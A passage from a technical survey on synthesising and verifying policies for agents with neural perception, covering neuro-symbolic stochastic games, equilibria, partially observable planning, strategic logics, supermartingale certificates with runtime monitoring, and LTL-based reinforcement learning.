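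In the parking example, the algorithm converged after 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds, with ε = 10⁻⁶. For each of the red vehicle's two local states, the final regions formed the product of two 8 × 8 grids, one for each vehicle's position, giving 4,096 regions per local state and 8,192 in total. The grids are 8 × 8 because the classifier's boundaries lie at whole numbers and each move is half a unit. Shifting the boundaries by one move adds lines at the half units, and further shifts land on existing lines.

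This regularity comes from the classifier used in the run, a linear model whose boundaries are exact grid lines. Yan and colleagues also describe a ReLU network with ten hidden units for the same task, but did not use it in that run. Its slanted boundaries would seldom line up with their shifted copies, so the final partition would probably be much finer. The hour-long run with two vehicles and an idealised classifier shows that the algorithm works, but gives little indication of how much computation a trained network would need.

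### Encoding temporal logic as discounted reward

For finite games, engineers can state temporal requirements directly. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes PRISM-games, a model checker that accepts formulas such as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [¬unsafe U goal]. This formula holds if the players in group C can ensure a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state, whatever the other players do. The tool computes the answer with a matrix game in every state, but it needs a finite list of states. The algorithm for neuro-symbolic games accepts only discounted rewards.

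A designer can encode some requirements as such rewards. The local state is a finite memory that changes in response to percepts, so it can hold the state of the formula's automaton if the formula's basic propositions are percepts. For a co-safe or LTLf formula, the designer gives a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters "accepted" and 0 otherwise. The value of the game is then the expectation of βᵀ, where T is the number of steps until acceptance and a run that never succeeds counts as 0.

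Since βᵀ is at most 1, this value is a lower bound on the probability of success, but the strategy that maximises it may not maximise the probability. With β = 0.6, a route that always succeeds after ten steps is worth 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006. A route that succeeds after two steps half the time is worth 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, so the algorithm chooses it. With β = 0.99, the algorithm chooses the safe route, which is worth 0.90 compared with 0.49 for the other. However, value iteration then needs about 1,375 rounds to reduce its error a millionfold, compared with 27 when β is 0.6.

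When a requirement is to avoid something, discounting makes a strategy look safer than it is. If a crash has a penalty of 1, the expected discounted penalty understates the probability of crashing, and a certain crash after ten steps adds only 0.006. In the parking example, the red vehicle starting from one corner of the square cannot avoid a crash before it reaches its spot, so the computed strategy drives away from the spot because a later crash has a smaller discounted penalty. If only the first N steps matter, dividing the expected penalty by βᴺ gives a valid upper bound on the crash probability, but for large N this bound is usually above 1 and therefore useless.

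An agent required to visit the kitchen infinitely often never finishes the task, so it cannot be rewarded for finishing. With any fixed discount, visits in the distant future barely affect the value, although whether the agent meets the requirement depends entirely on them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list undiscounted temporal logic over infinite horizons as an open problem for neuro-symbolic games.

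### Equilibria over a finite horizon

Most drivers have their own goals, which usually include avoiding a crash, but in a zero-sum game one driver's gain is the other's loss. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, therefore give each agent its own reward and look for an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

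In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently. A correlated equilibrium also allows a shared signal, like a traffic light. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the difference with three cars at a junction, where car 2's path crosses the other two. A car gets 5 for going and −5 for yielding, with large penalties for accidents and −10 each if everyone yields. The fairest Nash equilibrium gives every car between −9 and −10. If a shared coin toss decides whether car 2 or the other two go, each car's expected payoff is 0.

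The equilibria in the neuro-symbolic version must be subgame-perfect, meaning that the agents' strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history. Yan and colleagues look for the subgame-perfect equilibrium with the highest social welfare, the sum of the agents' expected rewards. They limit the game to K steps and do not discount rewards. When they wrote, it was an open problem whether infinite-horizon Nash equilibria always exist in concurrent stochastic games.

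With a fixed starting state and finitely many steps, the game unfolds into a finite tree. The planner runs the classifiers on each state in the tree without computing pre-images, so the networks can have any architecture. However, the result applies only to that starting state.

Backward induction, the standard way to solve such a tree, starts at the end and works back, choosing an equilibrium at each position. When several exist, choosing the one with the highest total reward can lead to a very poor total for the whole game. In a counterexample by Yan and colleagues, a later position has equilibria that give the two agents rewards of (0, 8), (0, 1.6) or (5, 2). Backward induction selects (0, 8) because its total is highest. Agent 1 would get nothing there, so at the start it chooses an alternative that gives (1, 1 + φ), where φ is negative, and the total is only 2 + φ.

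If the agents instead expected (5, 2) at the later position, agent 1 would go there and the total would be 7. The loss is 5 − φ, which has no upper limit because φ can be arbitrarily negative. Both outcomes are equilibria, but a choice that looks best at one position can worsen the incentives earlier in the game.

The exact remedy is to write the equilibrium conditions for the whole tree as one nonlinear program and maximise total reward at the start. The number of variables grows exponentially with the horizon, so Yan and colleagues propose frozen subgame improvement. This method starts from any subgame-perfect equilibrium, picks one history, and freezes the agents' behaviour everywhere else. It then improves the strategies along that history by solving a much smaller nonlinear program. Repeating this for other histories never lowers the total reward, and the agents always have an equilibrium,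 though it may not be the best one.

One test compared the new method with backward induction on a parking problem with a 5 × 4 grid, where one vehicle could earn a bonus by visiting a certain cell. For Nash equilibria over eight steps, the new method found a total of −4.5, while backward induction returned a suboptimal strategy that ignored the bonus. For correlated equilibria over only six steps, backward induction sent one vehicle to collect the bonus even though it then had no time to park, for a total of −2.5. The new method achieved a higher total and parked both vehicles. Percepts gave the exact cells, so the test compares the equilibrium algorithms without neural perception.

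Agents use neural perception in a collision-avoidance problem for two aircraft. Each aircraft has nine networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units. Every second, one network selects an instruction, such as "do not climb", based on the relative altitude, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The pilot then chooses an acceleration. The pilot's local state includes a level of trust in the system, which changes randomly in a way that depends on whether the pilot followed the instruction.

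| Seconds until loss of horizontal separation | States | Time to build the tree | Backward induction, Nash | Backward induction, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 3,174 | 4.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |
| 4 | 36,639 | 1,497 s | 26.7 s | 5.8 s |

Each extra second multiplied the number of states by about 12. Cooperation still showed a benefit over short horizons, as the equilibrium strategies brought the aircraft to a safe vertical separation sooner than the zero-sum strategies did. In a version that also rewarded trust and low fuel use, the pilots always followed the instructions when they had three seconds, but when they had four, one pilot's optimal strategy could be to ignore an instruction to save fuel.

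However, an equilibrium gives weaker assurance than a zero-sum strategy, whose value holds whatever the other agent does. The equilibrium values hold only if the other agent has the assumed rewards and follows the same equilibrium. A designer can arrange this for two aircraft running the same software, but not for an unknown driver.

### Acting on percepts alone

Full observation is a strong assumption for an agent that perceives its environment through a classifier. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption for a single agent. The agent knows its local state and percept but not the environment's state, so its policy uses a belief, a probability distribution over the environment states that fit the current percept. After each action, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and discards states that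 the classifier would not map to the new percept.

Values now belong to beliefs, and even one percept allows infinitely many beliefs. But the regions are still useful. Suppose a percept covers two regions, L and R. One plan is worth 1 from L and 0 from R, and another is worth 0.2 from L and 0.8 from R. If the agent believes it is in L with probability p, the plans are worth p and 0.8 − 0.6p, and it should choose whichever is greater. At p = 0.5, both are worth 0.5. An agent that knew its region would get 1 in L and 0.8 in R, an average of 0.9, so not knowing it lowers the expected value by 0.4.

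Each plan corresponds to an α-function, which is constant on each of finitely many regions. The value of a belief is the largest average that any α-function has under that belief. Yan and colleagues prove that the update in value iteration preserves this form, under assumptions on rewards and transitions like those for the game. Exact value iteration is therefore possible in principle, but the number of α-functions grows exponentially.

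The practical algorithm, NS-HSVI, updates only beliefs that the agent can reach from its starting belief. It keeps a lower bound on the optimal value, built from α-functions, and an upper bound, built from beliefs with known bounds on their values. It simulates the agent forward, heading for beliefs where the bounds are far apart, and tightens both bounds at each belief it visits. It splits the regions used by the lower bound only where an update requires it.

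This time the experiments used trained ReLU networks, for a parking task and for aircraft collision avoidance. The parking network is the one whose pre-image has 62 polygons for 16 percepts. Yan and colleagues compared NS-HSVI with SARSOP, a leading solver for finite models, which they ran on a finite approximation of the problem. NS-HSVI consistently gave tighter lower bounds but took longer, because operations on polyhedra are slow. They also compared two ways to represent a belief, as a set of weighted points and as a distribution spread over regions. Values computed with regions were less sensitive to small disturbances.

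When an agent faces an opponent and neither sees everything, each must reason about the other's beliefs, about the other's beliefs about its own, and so on. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* by letting the opponent see everything, including the first agent's percepts, so that it can reconstruct the agent's belief. This is a sensible worst case for safety, since a strategy that works against a fully informed opponent also works against one who knows less.

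The extended algorithm solves a one-round game at each belief instead of maximising over one agent's actions. The opponent sees the exact state, so its plan for the round can specify a different action in each of infinitely many states. Yan and colleagues simplify the update by proving that the opponent can minimise separately in each state over its finite set of actions. A linear program then solves the round. For any ε > 0, the algorithm terminates with lower and upper bounds on the value at the starting belief that differ by at most ε. This result assumes that the game has a value, which is not guaranteed when there are infinitely many states.

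One case study models a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A ReLU network, trained on a public dataset of road videos, takes two successive positions of a pedestrian and classifies the person as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The car chooses its acceleration based on this classification, and the pedestrian acts as an opponent who can step out or turn back at the worst moment for the car.

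The other case study is a pursuit in which the pursuer uses a network to find its position on a 3 × 3 grid. Yan and colleagues synthesised strategies for a precise network and a coarser one. With the coarser network, the pursuer repeatedly misjudged which cell it was in and moved the wrong way. The evader exploited these errors, and the pursuer did considerably worse. Before building the rest of a system, a designer can use this kind of comparison to decide how accurate its perception network needs to be. The reward is discounted in both models, so the limits on encoding temporal logic remain.

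### Whether a group can force an outcome

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) was designed for requirements about several agents. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ holds if the agents in group A have a joint strategy under which every outcome satisfies the temporal requirement ψ, however the other agents act. For example, ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ G ¬crash means that the car alone can ensure that no crash ever happens. The logic has no probabilities, so a single outcome that violates ψ rules out a strategy, however unlikely that outcome is.

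Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, check such formulas for agents with neural perception, over a limited number of steps. They translate the problem into mixed-integer linear programs, which combine linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit y = max(0, t), where t lies between −M and M, needs one variable d that is either 0 or 1:

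y ≥ t, y ≥ 0, y ≤ t + M(1 − d), y ≤ M · d.

These constraints force y = t when d is 1 and y = 0 when d is 0. A network becomes a collection of such constraints, repeated for every step, and a solver determines whether any values satisfy them all. Unlike the game trees of Yan and colleagues, the constraints can describe a range of starting states at once. However, they require a piecewise-linear network, and their number grows with the network's size.

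Akintunde and colleagues show that bounded checking is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME. It is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and no harder than problems for which a computer can check a proposed counterexample in exponential time. Without a limit on the number of steps, even reachability is undecidable.

That result rules out an algorithm that settles every case, but a method could still settle many. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checks full LTL requirements, including ones about infinite behaviour, for agents whose networks have memory. Its method refutes a requirement by finding a lasso, a violating run that eventually repeats forever. To prove a requirement, it looks for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves and in which the requirement holds. This is verification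 rather than synthesis, since the agents' networks are already fixed.

Recent work on strategic logic uses a neural network to find the strategy instead. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, use a language model to propose strategies and a model checker to certify them. The models it checks are finite and contain no neural perception. The network only guides the search, as in Sun and Shoukry's NNSynth.

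The requirements are written in NatATL, a version of ATL that allows only simple strategies. A strategy is an ordered list of rules, such as "if there is an obstacle, brake; if the goal is in view, stop; otherwise drive on", and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. A bound k limits the total size of the conditions across the group. Existing tools list the candidate strategies and check each one. The number of candidates can grow like (p + b)^(k²) · aᵏ for p basic propositions, b logical connectives and a actions. With p + b = 5, a = 3 and k = 4, that is about 12 trillion candidates.

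Aruta and colleagues give the game, the formula and the bound to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, which proposes a list of rules for each agent in the group. A program first rejects proposals that are badly formed or mention actions that do not exist. The checker then tests whether the strategy respects the bound and achieves the requirement against every response. The pipeline accepts only strategies that pass. If a strategy fails, the model receives the checker's diagnosis and can try again.

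The reported accuracy is 92 per cent, with 1,298 of 1,411 test instances counted as correct. In 41 of the other instances, the language model proposed a strategy that the checker rejected. In the remaining 72, it found no strategy although one exists in plain ATL, where strategies can be of any size.

This figure combines two kinds of success: certified strategies, and cases where the language model proposed nothing and a check in plain ATL confirmed that no strategy exists. It is not the share of solvable problems that the pipeline solved. Some of the 72 apparent misses may be right, because a problem can have a strategy but none simple enough to fit the bound. Aruta and colleagues also left out 51 instances in which the language model reached its output limit of 8,192 tokens. Counting these as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89 per cent.

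The pipeline took about 200 seconds on a game with 50 states, a group of 11 agents and a bound of 100. NatSTV, an existing tool, timed out at 14 states, three agents and a bound of 10. On games with six states, however, NatSTV needed less than a second and the pipeline about 70 seconds. The large bound exaggerates the pipeline's advantage on bigger games, because a higher bound greatly increases the number of candidates for a tool that lists them all, while a language model can still propose a short strategy, which remains valid under any higher bound.

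The two approaches also differ in what the designer learns when they find no strategy. If an exhaustive search finishes without finding one, none exists within the bound. If the language model fails, the plain ATL check can prove that no strategy of any size exists, but if the check finds a strategy, the designer still does not know whether a simple one would work.

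## Proving a neural policy correct with a certificate function

The methods so far all prove properties of a finite object, such as an interval MDP, a table of actions or a partition into regions. A certificate function proves that the continuous system itself meets the requirement, using how the function's value changes from one step to the next.

Engineers have long used certificate functions. A Lyapunov function decreases along every trajectory of a controlled system, which proves that the system settles at an equilibrium. A ranking function decreases each time a program repeats a loop, which proves that the program eventually stops. For a stochastic system, the function only has to decrease on average, and researchers call it a supermartingale certificate.

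Certificate functions are attractive because the policy can be almost any neural network. The designer does not have to round its inputs to cells, constrain its weights or distil it into a table, because the proof depends only on where the policy leads from each state. One function also replaces the whole abstract model. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* argues that certificates can therefore reduce the explosion in the number of states that makes abstractions computationally demanding, although the difficulty then lies in finding the function.

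### A certificate for a random walk

Suppose an agent moves on the non-negative integers and its charger is at 0. Under its policy, it steps down by 1 with probability 0.6 and up by 1 with probability 0.4, except that at 0 a downward step leaves it where it is. Its task is to visit the charger infinitely often.

There are infinitely many states, so no table can list them, but the function W(s) = s is enough for a proof. From any s above 0, its average value after one step is

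0.6 · (s − 1) + 0.4 · (s + 1) = s − 0.2.

W can never be negative. If the agent stayed away from the charger forever, W would fall by 0.2 per step on average, and its average value would eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. The agent therefore reaches the charger with probability 1. The same argument applies after every visit, so the agent returns infinitely often.

The function also bounds the average time to reach the charger. If the agent starts at s, the function's value starts at s and falls by 0.2 per step on average, so the agent needs at most s/0.2 = 5s steps on average, and for this walk the bound is exact.

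The proof requires the decrease to hold at every state, and here one line of algebra confirms that it does. When the policy and the certificate are both neural networks, no such algebra is available, so a program has to check the decrease.

### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for reach-avoid requirements. To prove that the agent reaches the target without entering the unsafe region with probability at least p, where p is below 1, they look for a continuous function V with four properties:

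1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. There is a fixed ε > 0 such that, from every state outside the target with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the average value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε.

Because of this steady decrease, the agent eventually reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or less and never rises on average reaches a level L with probability at most 1/L, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. Setting L = 1/(1 − p) shows that the agent reaches the unsafe region with probability at most 1 − p.

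In the random walk, suppose the agent starts at 3, the target is 0 and position 10 is unsafe. The function V(s) = s/3 equals 1 at the start and 3.33 at position 10, so it proves a success probability of at least 0.70. The function V(s) = (1.4ˢ − 1)/(1.4³ − 1) also falls on average at every step but equals 16 at position 10, so it proves at least 0.94. The true probability is 0.958. Both bounds are for the same policy, so a low bound can result from a poor certificate as well as a poor policy.

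### Training the policy and the certificate together

Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a neural network and search for it in a loop between a learner and a verifier.

1. Pre-train the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe region.
2. Train a certificate network on a grid of sample states, using a loss that penalises every violation of properties 2 to 4. The network's output unit cannot produce a negative number, which takes care of property 1.
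3. Check the properties over the whole state space. If they hold, return the policy and the bound p.
4. Otherwise, add the states where the check failed to the training data, train both networks further, make the check finer and return to step 3.

The learner only estimates the average next value of V from a few sampled successors. This does not affect soundness, because the verifier computes its own bound on that average.

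Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a time limit of three hours. For comparison, Žikelić and colleagues also trained certificates only for reaching the target and took the safety bound that those certificates implied. All three systems have two-dimensional states.

| System | Certified probability, safety considered afterwards | Certified probability, reach-avoid certificate |
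|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited control | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | none | 90.4% |

A further experiment started from weaker policies, pre-trained for 20 rounds instead of 100. When the loop trained only the certificate, it failed on all three systems. When it also trained the policy, it certified bounds of 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. Joint training helps because it can make the policy easier to certify. The linear system's bound was higher after 20 rounds of pre-training than after 100, so these figures depend on the training run and are probably not the best achievable.

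If the loop runs out of time, it returns "unknown". The policy may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have no certificate that this network can represent or this training can find. A finite abstraction is more informative here because it still produces a lower and an upper bound.

### How the verifier covers every state

To check the decrease condition over a continuous region, the verifier places a grid of points so that every state is within distance τ of a grid point, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. At each grid point, it divides the range of the noise into intervals and uses interval arithmetic to bound V after the next step for each interval. Summing these bounds, weighted by the intervals' probabilities, gives an upper bound on the average next value of V.

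The verifier then demands a decrease of more than τ · K at each grid point, where

K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

and L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants for the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Moving a distance τ away from a grid point changes V by at most τ · L_V. It changes the average next value by at most τ · L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1), because the move alters both the state and the action that the policy chooses there. A decrease larger than the sum of these two changes therefore guarantees some decrease at every state nearby.

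The method therefore still needs a grid, which may have to be very fine. If L_f is 1, L_π is 2 and L_V is 3, then K is 12, and a certificate that falls by slightly more than 0.012 per step needs τ = 0.001. Covering a region three units wide in each direction then takes about 9 million points in two dimensions and 90 billion in three. Halving K doubles the permissible spacing, so the training loss penalises large Lipschitz constants.

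This grid is nevertheless easier to handle than an abstraction with equally small cells. The verifier examines only the policy's action at each point, and it compares two numbers there instead of computing probabilities for every possible successor cell. The points are independent, so a computer can check them in parallel and discard each one afterwards. The guarantee also covers an unlimited number of steps, whereas the error bound in Sun and Shoukry's NNSynth grows with the horizon.

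Alternatively, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, can check the conditions. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* describes certificates that a learner fits to samples and a solver then checks for every state. This needs no explicit grid, but the solver may have to check a great many on/off patterns of the network's units.

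Either way, the verifier needs a trustworthy model. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the designer knows the dynamics, a valid Lipschitz constant for them and the distribution of the noise. As with DARSY, the verifier can accept a false proof if this constant is too low.

### Chaining certified policies

It is hard to prove a policy correct on a long task with a single certificate, so Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) split long tasks into shorter ones in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. They write requirements in a language called SPECTRL, as reach-avoid tasks joined by "then" and "or". Their algorithm turns a requirement into a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are reach-avoid tasks. It works through the graph from the start, trains a separate policy and certificate for each edge that might be useful, and searches for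 the highest probability of meeting the requirement that it can certify. The agent follows one policy until it reaches the next region, then switches to the next policy.

They tested this on a square divided into nine rooms, where the agent had to cross from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. A single policy trained for the whole journey occasionally hit a wall, and the original method could not certify any probability of success for it. When the task was split up, with a limit of four hours per piece, the algorithm certified nine edges, with bounds between 57.7 and 75.1 per cent. The best complete route used three policies with bounds of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, which multiply to give a guaranteed success probability of about 33 per cent.

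The trajectories plotted for the three chained policies never touched a wall, so 33 per cent may well be far below the true probability. But the bounds are multiplied together, so even if each were 90 per cent, a chain of ten policies would have a guarantee of only 35 per cent.

The 2023 paper tightens the bound for each piece. The certificate V must reach λ in the unsafe region and can rise by at most L_V · Δ in one step, where Δ is the longest distance the agent can move. The agent therefore needs at least N = (λ − 1)/(L_V · Δ) steps, rounded down, to reach that region. If V also shrinks on average by a factor γ at each step, the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ instead of 1/λ. With values typical of the nine rooms (γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1), this raises the guaranteed probability of success for λ = 100 from 99 to about 99.9 per cent. The gain is small at the bounds that the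 experiments reached. With λ = 4, the guarantee rises only from 75 to about 76 per cent.

### Certificates for all of LTL

SPECTRL cannot express a requirement to keep returning to the charger. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) presents a certificate that covers all omega-regular requirements, and so all of LTL. The certificate builds on Streett pairs, each of which consists of two sets of states (A, B). A run satisfies the pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. A deterministic Streett automaton can express any omega-regular requirement with a finite list of such pairs, so the designer forms the product of the system and the automaton and proves separately that each pair is satisfied.

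The proof for one pair is a non-negative function W, called a Streett supermartingale. On average, W must fall by at least a fixed ε in states of A outside B, may rise by at most a fixed M in states of B, and must not rise anywhere else. Only visits to B can raise W on average, so if a run kept visiting A after its last visit to B, the expected decreases would eventually have to take W below its lower bound of zero.

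For the random walk, A contains every state and B contains only the charger. The function W(s) = s is a Streett supermartingale with ε = 0.2 and M = 0.4. For the requirement FG safe, A contains the unsafe states and B is empty, so the certificate's expected value can never increase and the agent can visit unsafe states only finitely many times.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy illustrate the general case with a process that starts at 0 and moves, with equal probability, either up through all the positive integers or down through the odd negative ones. The process must visit even numbers infinitely often or eventually stay negative. This requirement holds with probability 1, although neither half does on its own. The certificate equals 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even numbers. It falls when the process leaves a positive odd number, rises only when the process leaves an even number, and stays at 1 on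 the negative branch.

The conditions need to hold only on a supporting invariant, a set of states that contains the start and that the agent never leaves. Without one, a certificate might have to work in states that the agent can never reach, where the requirement may be false. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy fix the general form of the policy, the certificate and the invariant, for example as piecewise linear functions with unknown coefficients, then find all three with a single call to an SMT solver. Their prototype handles systems with piecewise linear dynamics and does not synthesise neural policies.

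Streett supermartingales can prove only that a requirement holds with probability 1, which may be impossible for a robot exposed to strong gusts. According to *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026), two papers from 2025 provide certificates that prove lower bounds on the probability that an omega-regular requirement holds. One is by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, and the other is by Henzinger, Mallik, Sadeghi and Žikelić.

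### When a certificate exists

Some correct policies have no Streett supermartingale, so failing to find one does not show that a policy is incorrect. Abate, Contro and colleagues cite a result from Kura and Unno's *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) that a Streett supermartingale exists exactly when the average number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite.

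A small change to the random walk violates this condition. If the agent steps up and down with probability 0.5 each, it still reaches the charger with probability 1, and so returns infinitely often, but the average time to reach it is infinite. W(s) = s no longer falls on average, and by Kura and Unno's result no other function would work either, so this type of certificate cannot prove the requirement even though it holds.

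In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) close the gap for systems with countably many states, such as this walk. They break an omega-regular requirement into the simpler statements that the agent never leaves certain regions once it is inside them and that it reaches these regions with probability 1. If the whole requirement holds with a lower probability, they add the statement that the agent stays within a suitable set of states with at least that probability. Complete certificates for reaching a region with probability 1 already existed for countable state spaces, and they also cover the fair walk.

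As a result, every omega-regular requirement that holds with probability 1 on such a system now has a certificate. If the requirement holds with a lower probability, a certificate exists for a bound as close to that probability as the designer likes. An earlier complete method had to assign a probability distribution to each state instead of a number, which made it hard to automate.

The decomposition also applies to continuous states, which robots usually have, but the completeness result for certificates does not yet cover them. Knowing that a certificate exists also does not help a designer find one, or ensure that a network of a given size can represent it.

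### Reading a certificate off a value function

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a network to assign each state s a value V^π(s), the average discounted reward that policy π will collect from s, with discount factor γ. Abate, Contro and colleagues proved in May 2026 that, with suitable rewards, this value function contains a certificate.

Their theorem is simplest when the agent has to visit a target set infinitely often. It gets a reward of 1 in every target state and 0 elsewhere, so its value can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). If the average time to reach the target is at most some fixed H from every state, then

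W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V^π(s)

is a Streett supermartingale. Outside the target, the agent collects nothing now, so V^π(s) equals γ times the average value after one step. The average value after one step is therefore higher than V^π(s), by a factor of 1/γ, and W falls. The bound H keeps V^π from becoming too small, and guarantees that W falls by at least (1 − γ) · γ^(H−1).

This bound matters in the original random walk because the average time to reach the charger from position s is 5s, which grows without limit. With γ = 0.9, the function from the theorem falls by 0.42 on average from position 1, by 0.026 from position 10 and by about a ten-millionth from position 50. No fixed ε works for all positions, so this W is not a certificate, although the simpler function W(s) = s is. If a wall limits the walk to positions up to 50, the theorem applies, but with a tiny ε.

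For a general Streett pair, the agent must also receive a reward in states from which it will never visit A or B again. The designer rarely knows which states those are, so the paper gives a second scheme that needs only the formula. It rewards visits to B, penalises visits to A outside B, and discounts only at those visits. The theorem for this scheme assumes a fixed bound on the average number of visits to A before the next visit to B.

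Abate, Contro and colleagues tested both schemes on a slippery 20 × 20 maze, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. They wrote eight LTL requirements and chose two policies for each, one that satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and one that does not. They computed the value functions exactly and checked the certificate conditions in every reachable state. The certificates were valid for all the satisfying policies and none of the others, which agreed with the results from the model checker PRISM.

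This confirms the theorem but does not show whether the method is useful in practice, since a model checker can already solve a 400-cell maze. On a continuous system, a network would only approximate V^π, and small errors could make the check fail. If γ is 0.99 and H is 100, the guaranteed decrease is 0.0037 on a scale from 0 to 100, so errors of about 0.002 could be enough. A certificate that passes the check is valid however the designer obtained it, even if the theorem's assumptions do not hold, but the designer must still supply the invariant.

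At the time of their paper, Abate, Contro and colleagues knew of no method that learns supermartingale certificates from data for omega-regular requirements. Neural certificates existed for simpler requirements, such as termination, stability and reach-avoid.

### Monitoring a certificate after deployment

A certificate is valid only for the model that the verifier used. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the certificate's value may no longer decrease on average. One step is not enough to detect this, because the value of even a valid certificate often rises by chance. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) presents a statistical test that monitors one run of the deployed system and raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the average decrease no longer holds.

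The monitor tests the certificate by simulating a bet against it. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it before each step. The wealth rises if the change in the certificate is above the allowed average and falls if it is below. In the random walk, the allowed average change is −0.2. Suppose the stake is set so that a step up multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and a step down multiplies it by 0.9. If the model is right, the average factor is 0.4 × 1.15 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1, so the wealth does not rise on average. Since the wealth is also non-negative, the inequality behind reach-avoid certificates shows that the probability of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5 per cent over a run of any length.

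If the real walk steps up with probability 0.5, the monitor's wealth typically grows by 1.7 per cent per step and reaches 20 after about 175 steps. If the probability is only 0.42, the decrease condition is still violated, but the monitor's wealth typically takes about 3,600 steps away from the charger to reach 20, even with the best fixed stake.

Giacobbe and colleagues also found in their experiments that smaller faults were harder to detect. When the heating in a simulated building became 12 per cent less effective, their best monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. When the loss was 8 per cent, the median rose to 3,043. When a controller lost 5 per cent of its control input, every monitor failed to raise an alarm in more than half of the runs, although the condition was violated throughout.

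A certificate often fails in only one part of the state space, so monitors work better when they learn from earlier visits to nearby states. Averaged over 18 modified control systems, monitors that did this raised an alarm in 83.8 per cent of runs, compared with 29.7 per cent for monitors that weighted all past observations equally. For neural controllers with learned certificates, the corresponding rates were 43.1 and 10.7 per cent when the monitors tested only whether the certificate was rising on average. These two figures are harder to interpret because some of the modified systems may not have violated the condition.

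An alarm does not mean that the agent has failed or will fail, because the policy may still meet its requirement without this particular certificate, just as the fair walk still reaches its charger. Giacobbe and colleagues do not specify how the agent should respond to an alarm, but suggest that future work could use alarms to trigger a shield or a repair of the policy.

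## Learning the policy from the formula by reinforcement learning

A supermartingale certificate can be trusted only if the verifier has the right equations, noise distribution and Lipschitz constant. Reinforcement learning doesn't need any of these, because the agent learns by trying actions and observing the results. It adjusts its policy to collect more reward, and an automaton built from the formula determines when it gets a reward.

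Reinforcement learning works on systems that the methods described so far cannot handle. Finite abstractions rarely go beyond seven state variables, but *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to follow formulas on a simulated four-legged robot controlled through the torque at each leg joint. It also tested both camera images and laser range readings as input. It trained each method on 15 million steps, a tiny fraction of what DARSY sampled for MountainCar, which has only two state variables. A trained network can also follow formulas that were not used in training, whereas a planner has to solve its abstraction again for each new formula.

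In return, the designer gives up the proof that the policy satisfies the formula. The agent also has to make mistakes to learn, so it is usually trained in a simulator unless a shield blocks dangerous actions.

### Turning the formula into a reward

Ordinary Büchi automata are unsuitable for MDPs because they are nondeterministic, so most learning methods use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which restricts the nondeterministic choices to a few explicit jumps.

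Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, illustrate this with the formula F red ∨ FG green. The agent can satisfy it by visiting red once, or by eventually staying on green forever. No finite stretch of behaviour can show that the agent will stay on green forever, so the automaton starts in a state with two possible jumps. The first leads to a part that accepts once the agent visits red, and the second to a part that accepts only if every later state is green. The agent can choose these jumps as extra actions, and can delay the second until it is in a green region that it knows how to stay in. After a jump, the automaton is deterministic.

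Training then works as follows.

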